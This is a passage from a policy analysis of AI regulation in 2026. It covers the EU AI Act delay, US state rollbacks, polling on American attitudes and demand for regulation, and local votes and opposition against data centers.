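The official reason for the delay was missing standards. The Act sets general requirements, which European standards bodies are supposed to turn into procedures that companies can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement is meant to give companies those standards before the requirements apply. Without them, a small firm would have to guess what counts as adequate oversight, and regulators in 27 countries might each judge it differently.

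The other argument was competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European AI.

Digital rights groups objected that people would wait 16 months longer for protection against faulty decisions about jobs and loans. The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their developers later significantly change the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable but may never have to under the new one.

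The argument for waiting until the standards are ready is reasonable, since enforcing requirements that nobody can yet interpret would mostly favor companies with large legal departments. But it justifies a delay only until the standards exist, and companies supply many of the experts who write them. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once it judged the standards ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council fixed those dates instead, which removed one opportunity for quiet lobbying but gave companies the full delay whether or not they need it. If the standards are still not ready in late 2027, the same argument could be used to seek another delay.

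This sequence could have happened without any fall in public demand for regulation. The case for delay was based on costs and readiness, not on voters wanting less regulation. Surveys that asked Europeans the same question before and after 2024 could show whether demand fell.

The new ban on sexual images is better evidence. EU lawmakers added it after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualized pictures of real people around the turn of the year. The ban on this widely reported harm starts within months, while the same law delayed the duties on hiring software by more than a year. A difference in salience can explain both decisions, but a general change in how much AI regulation Europeans wanted can't easily do so. The amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, so they were not simply a retreat.

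### What the surviving provisions had in common

The provisions that survived mostly deal with harms voters can picture, such as a fake nude, an arrest based on a bad match, or a rejection with no explanation. Lawmakers dropped or postponed duties to assess and document risks, which have real benefits that individuals rarely notice. Those duties also cost more to meet. A company can add a notice to its website in a day, but an annual impact assessment needs staff. European conformity assessments also required standards that didn't exist.

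Taking effect early also helped some rules survive. Nobody reopened the EU's original bans, which had applied since February 2025, while Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk rules were cut back before they took effect. But the facial recognition bans in New Orleans and Virginia were already in force when they were repealed. Those bans required no spending on compliance, so repeal wasted nobody's investment, and police departments stood to gain a tool.

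Changes of party control mattered less than the definition of durability might suggest. Democrats controlled Colorado and New Orleans throughout. Virginia elected a Republican governor in 2021, but a Democratic state senator, Scott Surovell, sponsored the bill that replaced the ban. Apart from California's expiry, every cutback came within about two years of adoption, while companies were still preparing to comply or attention to the event that had prompted the rule was fading. This list includes only rules that lawmakers cut back, so it can't show how often that happens. The city bans are a better guide, and most are still in force after five years or more.

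In Virginia and Colorado, the limits that lasted required less of police and companies than the stricter laws they replaced. The main exception to this pattern is the city bans, which are among the strictest rules any American government has placed on an AI technology. They survived where the opposition came from a single police department and, in most cases, no company thought the city was worth a fight.

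## What Americans think about AI, and how much it matters to them

Colorado's legislators could weaken their AI law at little political risk because few voters had heard of it. Whether Congress could do the same depends on three things that polls measure separately: what people think of AI, whether they want more regulation of it, and how much they care. Since 2022, these three measures have moved at different times and by different amounts. Answers also depend so much on wording that only a question repeated by the same pollster can show a trend.

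### Attitudes to AI

The longest record comes from a Pew question on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
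| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT reached the public, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of AI (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The 2022 result was almost the same as the 2021 one, so the change of wording can't explain the jump.

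Gallup and Bentley University have a less consistent record. Each spring they ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023) drew on 5,458 adults, Bentley-Gallup (2024) on 5,835, and the May 2026 survey on 3,270. The table combines figures from Bentley-Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

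| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Same answer, ages 18 to 29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |

By mid-2026, the improvement on harm in this series had almost disappeared, although businesses kept more than half of the trust they had gained. A forecaster using the series a year earlier could reasonably have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI. Opinion began to worsen earlier among adults under 30 than among everyone else. The share of them who see more harm than good was lowest in 2024, at 27%, and has risen by 20 points since.

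Other pollsters also found opinion getting worse. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of the 1,397 adults in a Quinnipiac telephone poll in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Hostility didn't grow steadily, since Pew's figures stayed flat from 2023 to 2025 while Gallup's improved, but YouGov's and Quinnipiac's had clearly worsened by the spring of 2026.

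Levels of opinion are harder to compare across polls than trends. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Only 39% were negative in Gallup's May poll, but most of the 18-point difference probably comes from Gallup's middle answer, which 52% chose, rather than a change in opinion since May. In all five random-sample surveys that Roser compared, including these two, more people were negative than positive.

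The main exception is a survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects from companies. Just Capital (2026) found that the share of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in the fall of 2025 to 70% in April 2026. In February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that only 17% expected a positive effect on the country over ten years. Annenberg let people answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and others said they weren't sure. If half of the people who gave these answers had chosen "positive", the figure would still be only about 38%, so these answers explain less than half of the gap between the surveys. People may think that AI does harm now and will do good later, but that would not explain why Just Capital's figure rose while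 Gallup's got worse over the same months. The other repeated surveys agree more with one another, which is a reason to trust them more, but Just Capital's result still deserves some weight.

### Who wants more regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also asks people whether government regulation of AI has been too weak, too strong or about right. The share answering "too little" rose from 65% in February and March 2026 to 68% in June and July, but each survey had about 1,300 respondents and the increase is within sampling error (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, when only 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want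 More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The University of Southern California (USC) put a question like Annenberg's to 2,980 adults that October, and 76% answered "too little" (Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

The table shows the answers of different groups. The figures are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| | Annenberg, summer 2026: too little | Navigator, October 2026: want more | USC, October 2026: too little |
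|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 66% | 76% |
| Democrats | 80% | 74% | 86% |
| Republicans | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| Most frequent AI users | 63% | 62% | 73% |
| People who don't use AI | 71% | – | 76% |

People who use AI most are only slightly less supportive of regulation than people who don't use it at all. Many people who like AI also want it regulated. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 43% of those who expected AI to have a "very positive" effect on the country thought the government had done too little. Navigator found that 57% of people who love the technology wanted more regulation.

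The gap between the parties depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. On regulation, the gap is 13 to 22 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points.

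The gap on regulation may be wider partly because people who answer "too little" are also judging the government. A Democrat and a Republican who are equally worried about AI can disagree about whether President Trump is handling it well. Even so, the parties are closer on AI than on most issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight subjects. The partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation, where 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a difference of 65 points.

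### How much AI matters to voters

Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup (2026)). The closest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Its share was no higher in the preceding months, although people could name more than one problem. The category could overstate concern about AI because it covers all computing, or understate it because someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment".

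AI has also ranked low when pollsters gave people a list of issues, even though a list can remind them of issues they might have forgotten. It got 1% in the post-election Cygnal poll that Mills reported. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, although half of them thought it was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor had no reason to want AI to come last, since it was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whose unsuccessful campaign for Congress had made him a target of the AI industry.

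Other results show AI becoming more important to Americans. Blue Rose Research (2026), a slide deck from a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI's share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes. Inflation was at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 41%.

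Questions about AI alone give the highest figures. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of voters called it "extremely" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it "very" urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

These results are compatible. Imagine 100 voters, grouped by where AI stands among their concerns:

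| Where AI stands | Voters | Would name it as the top problem | Would put it in their top five | Would call it urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second to fifth | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower, but urgent | 56 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Not urgent | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1 | 21 | 77 |

The totals match the results from Gallup, Navigator and Fox News. Those polls questioned different people in different months, so the example shows only that all three results could describe the same public. The 1% is the relevant figure for whether AI will decide elections, and the 77% for whether a politician would be unpopular for opposing all regulation. Navigator's 21% is a better guide to whether AI is becoming an ordinary political issue, because people can include AI only by leaving out another issue.

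Navigator's figure rose quickly, by about five points a month in the fall, but the increase came during an election campaign. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* reports that a network of political groups whose backers include Anthropic had spent about $12 million supporting Bores since February. Leading the Future, an industry network, had announced about $100 million in backing the year before. If campaign coverage caused much of the increase in Navigator's figure, some of that increase should disappear in 2027. If AI's share stays near 20% through the spring, with no election and no new scandal, that will be much better evidence that people care more about AI.

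An experiment suggests that some voters would react if they knew where candidates stood on AI. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has campaigned against preemption. They told each respondent that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions, with both party and position chosen at random, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Voters of both parties favored candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support among voters of both parties.

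The random assignment makes the comparison between positions fairly convincing, but the experiment doesn't show how many votes would change, because people had nothing else to consider and gave up nothing by answering. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 43% said they would sign but only 3% did. A real voter would also have to learn the candidate's position, which few campaigns have explained.

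### Do the polls fit the thermostatic model?

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Navigator's measure of demand for regulation rose by six points while federal law barely changed. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as it usually does, the real increase could be anywhere from one to eleven points. Annenberg also found an increase, of 2.5 points in four months, which is about the same pace. Among people who took part both times, the increase was 3.4 points. Neither Annenberg result is statistically significant.

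If demand for regulation rose without a change in the law, the thermostatic model implies that people came to want stricter rules in absolute terms, or came to believe that the government was doing less. The first explanation fits the idea that people are reacting to the spread of AI. The share of American adults who use chatbots has grown to about half, and roughly a quarter of adults use one every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But news about AI also increased, and someone can want stricter rules after reading about layoffs or cyberattacks without using a chatbot. Annenberg's results are also slight evidence against personal use as the cause, because the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between its two surveys, perhaps because of the summer, while demand for regulation did not fall.

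The second explanation is that people reacted to policy after all. In December 2025 Trump signed his order against state AI laws, and Colorado cut back its AI Act the following May. Neither changed federal law much, but people may respond to announced deregulation as they did to announced defense budgets. Most people probably never heard about Colorado's change. Trump's order got more publicity, but no poll asked the same people about it before and after.

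The theory that people react against the president's party predicts rising demand for regulation under Trump, and demand did rise. But it rose six points in ten months, many times faster than the 0.41 points a year by which opinion on business regulation has historically moved against the president. A reaction to Trump could still explain part of the rise.

Pew's results for each party are better evidence of a party effect. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be worried from 2021 on, but their concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. Pew's national figure stayed flat while the parties moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026)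 also found Democrats more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Voters seem to trust regulators more when their own party appoints them.

But concern among Democrats had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so something other than party must have caused that increase. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. A reasonable reading of the record is that the technology raised concern in both parties, and the change of president then affected which party was more worried. If so, a Democratic president in 2029 might calm Democrats and worry Republicans without changing the national total much. Under the simple version of the party account, national demand would fall instead.

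### States and countries with AI rules

If the policy account is right, people who already have strict AI rules should want fewer new ones. Comparing places with and without rules could help to test this, but the available comparisons are weak. Toscano and Stone surveyed Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah separately. Utah has had a law since 2024 that makes companies disclose some uses of chatbots. Support for regulating AI in the six states was about as strong as in the whole country or stronger, and Utahns reacted slightly more negatively than average to candidates on the industry's side. These results give no sign that a state law reduces demand for regulation, but Utah's law is mild, and most of the questions were about whether people supported particular measures, not whether they wanted more than they had.

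USC's results by region don't show a thermostatic pattern either. The share answering "too little" was highest in the West, at 80%, and lowest in the South, at 73%. The West includes California, which has passed more AI laws than most states. The West also has more Democrats than the South, and the gap between the parties is larger than the gap between the regions.

Countries differ more in their AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India. Germany is under the EU's AI Act, and Britain and the United States have no comparable law, so those three results fit the thermostatic model. China's doesn't, because it has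 had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The question is also a poor measure of whether people want more regulation than they already have, since a German who is satisfied with the AI Act should still agree that AI requires regulation. The Act's main duties hadn't started by then either, so few Germans could have noticed a difference.

Wealth is another problem for such comparisons. Among the 37 countries covered in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), concern about AI is especially widespread in the high-income ones. Rich countries also tend to have more regulation, so a comparison across countries could make rules appear to cause concern when both are simply more common in rich countries.

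### What could change opinion

**Personal use** of AI makes people less hostile to it but has a smaller effect on their demand for regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of those who had used it a little and 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. These groups made up 21%, 45% and 34% of respondents. If everyone held the views of the heaviest users, the share expecting a negative effect would fall from 39% to 29%, but the share who think government has done too little would fall only from 68% to 63%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who like AI are more likely to use it. This is a reason to doubt that demand for regulation will disappear as AI becomes familiar. Hostility also persisted through two years of rapid adoption.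 Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that Americans used chatbots more than ever and that more of them expected harm than benefit.

**Job losses** already worry many Americans. In Annenberg's first survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Toscano and Stone found that 27% were fairly or very worried about losing their job to AI within two years, while 2% thought they already had. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) connects AI with rising worry that people who want work can't find it, although AI may not be taking many jobs yet. In Navigator's October poll, people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious about AI than people who were confident (49% compared with 29%).

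A recession could therefore increase hostility to AI whether or not AI caused it. Worry might differ between the parties. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans. If layoffs came first to places that vote Republican, this gap could close and an AI bill would be easier to pass in Congress. But the studies of trade and robots suggest that many people who lost work would blame something other than AI.

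**An accident** would probably change how much AI matters to people more than what they think of it, because many already worry about the worst outcomes. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Many of these people rarely think about the subject. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where preferences about regulation have been highly sensitive to perceived risks and major events. Opposition to new reactors after Three Mile Island outlasted the news coverage by years.

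Party leaders have not yet settled into opposite positions on AI. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. If one party's presidential candidate makes regulating AI a central promise, the other party's voters could turn against regulation quickly, as Republican voters turned against trade agreements in 2016. A swing that large would exceed the effect that personal use of AI has had on opinion so far. The split would also make AI matter more to voters and make a bipartisan law less likely.

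### How firm these opinions are

Annenberg questioned mostly the same people twice, four months apart, which gives a direct measure of how stable their opinions are. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 means that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, even though people should find it easier to report a behavior consistently than an opinion. Opinions about AI's effect are therefore moderately stable over four months. Many people changed their answer somewhat, but they aren't inventing their opinions on the spot. Opinions on local questions can change faster, as opposition to nearby data centers rose by 12 points between the same two surveys.

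Voters have less developed opinions about particular arguments. Toscano and Stone showed them quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. When the quotation was OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement about the gains from faster scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. For the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. Roughly four in ten voters neither agreed nor disagreed with each of these two statements. More voters (44%) agreed with a critical statement by Senator Josh Hawley than with any of the industry's arguments, and 60% agreed with a call by Pope Leo XIV for AI builders to cultivate moral judgment. The Pope's statement is hard to disagree with, though, and agreeing with it does not imply a position on any bill.

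Public support for caution on AI has held up against the counterarguments pollsters have tried. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports another Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many found it convincing, but majorities in both parties still favored all five regulatory proposals, which were under consideration in Congress. This is better evidence than a simple poll that these opinions are firm, but an argument in a survey is weaker than a $100 million campaign backed by a party leader.

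Support for particular measures varies far more than support for regulation in general, partly because of how the questions are asked. When asked about one measure at a time, about 80% of the voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults chose from a list of policies in June. The most popular, a tax on AI that would pay for a dividend, got 39.9%, while 17.7% wanted a ban on AI and only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. A list makes people decide which measures they care about, and Congress has to make a similar choice because its floor time is limited.

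Support for fining AI companies also depends on the type of harm. Toscano and Stone found that 70% supported major fines if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and the same share did if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was 69% if it shut down a power plant, 58% if it made a serious error in a legal case, and 43% if it gave incorrect help with schoolwork. Voters agree most about severe harms that they can easily picture, which lawmakers in Colorado and the EU were also least willing to leave unregulated. Rules on paperwork and routine errors would have less public support when companies ask for changes.

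Voters agree even less on who should regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to pick the three institutions they most trusted to do it, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose the AI companies. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, while 33% were unsure. Sponsors of a bill that preempts state laws and sponsors of one that leaves them alone could therefore both claim public support, and most voters would have no firm opinion about which bill was better.

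## Local opposition to data centers

American towns and counties have already turned hostility to AI into binding rules on data centers. By August 2026, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned them, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The count comes from Heatmap Pro, a service that tracks local fights over energy and computing projects.

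### Why the rules came here first

A data center is easier to vote against than an AI model because it is built in a particular place. Lundry tracked 47 local measures on 3 November and found that the side wanting restrictions averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't. On procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on any large development, that side averaged 51%.

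Local law also lets a small group of opponents force a decision. Citizen petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 ballot measures in a September count by Montminy (2026), *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Voters in Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning to get a say over a planned data center by a margin of about 40 votes out of 627. Getting a statewide measure on the ballot is much harder. Organizers in Ohio who wanted to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, though they plan to try again for 2027. Opponents can also vote out council members. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four over a single project, according to *The People Have Spoken* (2026) by Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers.

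Neighbors of data centers bear the noise, water demand and loss of farmland, while the computing serves people everywhere. Electricity costs extend beyond the neighborhood. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven states on the eastern grid existed only to connect private data centers. They cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into charges that all retail customers pay. People far from any site therefore have some reason to object. However, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that in most of the country the data center boom has probably added less to bills than storm damage and utilities' other spending.

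It is unclear how much of the opposition is about electricity bills. When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher bills came first, at 23%. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people, worries about the community's quality of life explained twice as much of the variation in support for a project as electricity prices did. People may name bills because that objection is the easiest to put into words.

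### How opinion turned

Poll answers depend heavily on how close the data center would be. Stockton University found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 65% opposed one in their own town. The table therefore uses only questions about data centers in the respondent's area, and it compares each pollster only with its own earlier result. The figures come from Change Research (2026), Heatmap Pro, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

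| Pollster | Opposed at first | Opposed later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | +39 |
| Heatmap Pro | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) | +33 |
| Emerson College Polling | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) | +21 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | +12 |

Heatmap Pro asked about data centers in four polls with the same wording and found more opposition each time, so one unusual poll can't explain the rise. Opposition grew by 19 points between the February and May polls but by only 5 points between May and August. The slowdown may mean that few persuadable people were left.

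In the CBS News exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. Majorities in cities, suburbs and the countryside opposed one.

### Are data centers a stand-in for AI?

In June 2026 Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, reported that only 8% of people who oppose data centers know of one near their home. The firm surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May, with extra respondents in five states where companies are building, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The survey measured what people know, not how close they live to a data center, so the headline on Bove's article is mistaken in claiming that only 8% live near one. The same article cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data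 center, so many opponents probably have one nearby without knowing it.

Milltown's poll is also an outlier. It found that 34% of respondents opposed a data center near their home and 38% favored one, in the same month that Heatmap Pro found 70% opposed. Even if everyone who gave neither answer had been opposed, the total would be only 62%.

Pew found that living near a data center makes little difference to people's opinions, which is evidence that proximity isn't the main cause of opposition. The finding also makes it less likely that people will get used to data centers, as many did to nuclear plants, although new data centers are far larger than the ones most people live near now.

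Opponents of data centers may be reacting to AI rather than to a building they know. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, told Fortune, "What they oppose is AI." Vila thinks many people see stopping data centers as the way to stop AI development. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute tested a version of this idea in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which asked randomly chosen groups about a data center, a distribution warehouse, a landfill or a nuclear plant. It found that people judged the other three on their own merits but judged a data center by their view of the AI industry.

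Other evidence, however, suggests that local opposition is only weakly related to views of AI. Views of AI's effect on the country barely changed between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, while opposition to local data centers rose. Heavy AI users are less negative about AI, yet 60% of them oppose a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never use AI. Change Research found that mentioning AI raised opposition to data centers from 51% to 55% when the question was about the whole country, but made almost no difference when it was about the local area.

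Dislike of the AI industry probably explains why data centers meet more resistance than parcel warehouses, but not why opposition rose so fast in 2026. News about electricity bills, large new proposals and other towns' victories could explain the rise, but these polls can't show how much each contributed. So an AI safety law would probably leave much of the anger about data centers in place. Local bans haven't satisfied the demand for AI rules either, since the share of Americans who think the government has done too little stayed at about two-thirds while the bans spread.

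### The votes of 3 November

Voters passed the 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that favored them, according to Bonatesta. Seven of the 13 were non-binding, and four were the Wilmington rezonings. Of the other two, one would have allowed data centers on land in Boulder City, Nevada, and one would have upheld the terms set by the village of Ashville, Ohio, for negotiating with a developer.

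The side wanting restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Its 430 voters rejected, by about three to one, a proposal to require an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot text didn't mention data centers. Lundry's tracker includes six more measures than Bonatesta's list and has the same single exception. Across all 47 measures, the side wanting restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

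These places are not a random sample, because most measures reached the ballot after residents had organized against data centers. A vote in a town with no proposed project might be closer, though the national polls suggest the restrictive side would usually still win.

Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals.

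People disagree about how much data centers mattered in the 2026 midterms. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which most voters rated data centers a top issue. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters in an exit poll published by Climate Power, an advocacy group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the one part of that issue people could vote down.

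Lundry's view fits the numbers best. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but 90% said the same about government corruption and 89% about the cost of living. When TrueDot.ai asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centers, which ranked 14th of 15 issues. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so they were doing well even in places with no fight over data centers.

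In Texas the two candidates didn't clearly disagree about data centers. Abbott had praised the state as the "epicenter of AI development" less than a year before he called for sweeping restrictions on data centers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Data centers may have moved a point or two in a close race, and nobody has shown a larger effect. But politicians respond to the effect they think data centers had. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that candidates' online posts about data centers had already gone from mostly positive to clearly negative between 2024 and 2026, and that Republicans' posts were more negative than Democrats'.

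### How much building has opposition stopped?

Three trackers count different sets of projects. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition, using Heatmap Pro's continuous survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also counts delayed projects. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports the narrowest count, the climate company Relae's tally of projects stopped because of community opposition.

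| Tracker | What it counts | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News | Canceled after sustained opposition | January–September | – | $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | Stopped by opposition | July–September | 16 | – |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter alone, Heatmap Pro estimates about $130 billion, while McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives $64 billion. Heatmap Pro thinks its estimate is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

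Developers would have spent the canceled $260 billion over several years, so planned construction is a better comparison than the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year. About $3 trillion of American projects, 3,146 of them, are due to start between 2026 and 2030, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. That is roughly 630 projects and $600 billion a year. Relae's 16 projects a quarter, or 64 a year, are about a tenth of the annual number of projects. Heatmap Pro's total, about $350 billion at an annual rate, is nearly 60% of the annual value.

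The true figure is probably closer to the lower one. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to build on, and some of the canceled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or money. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) judged early in the year that aging grids and connection delays were a far greater risk to the boom than local opposition. Cancellations have increased since then, but they would have to increase much more for local opposition to become the greater risk.

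### Moratoriums, tax breaks and electricity prices

Most states have considered limits on data centers without adopting any. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium on construction. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium, according to Data Center Watch. Most of the moratorium bills set an end date, such as March 2027 in Georgia, November 2029 in Oklahoma and July 2030 in Vermont.

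New York's legislature passed a data center bill in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late August. Instead, she ordered the state's environmental agency in July to pause certain permits for up to a year while it studies the effects. Texas also paused permits for large data centers. Neither pause is a lasting policy constraint yet.

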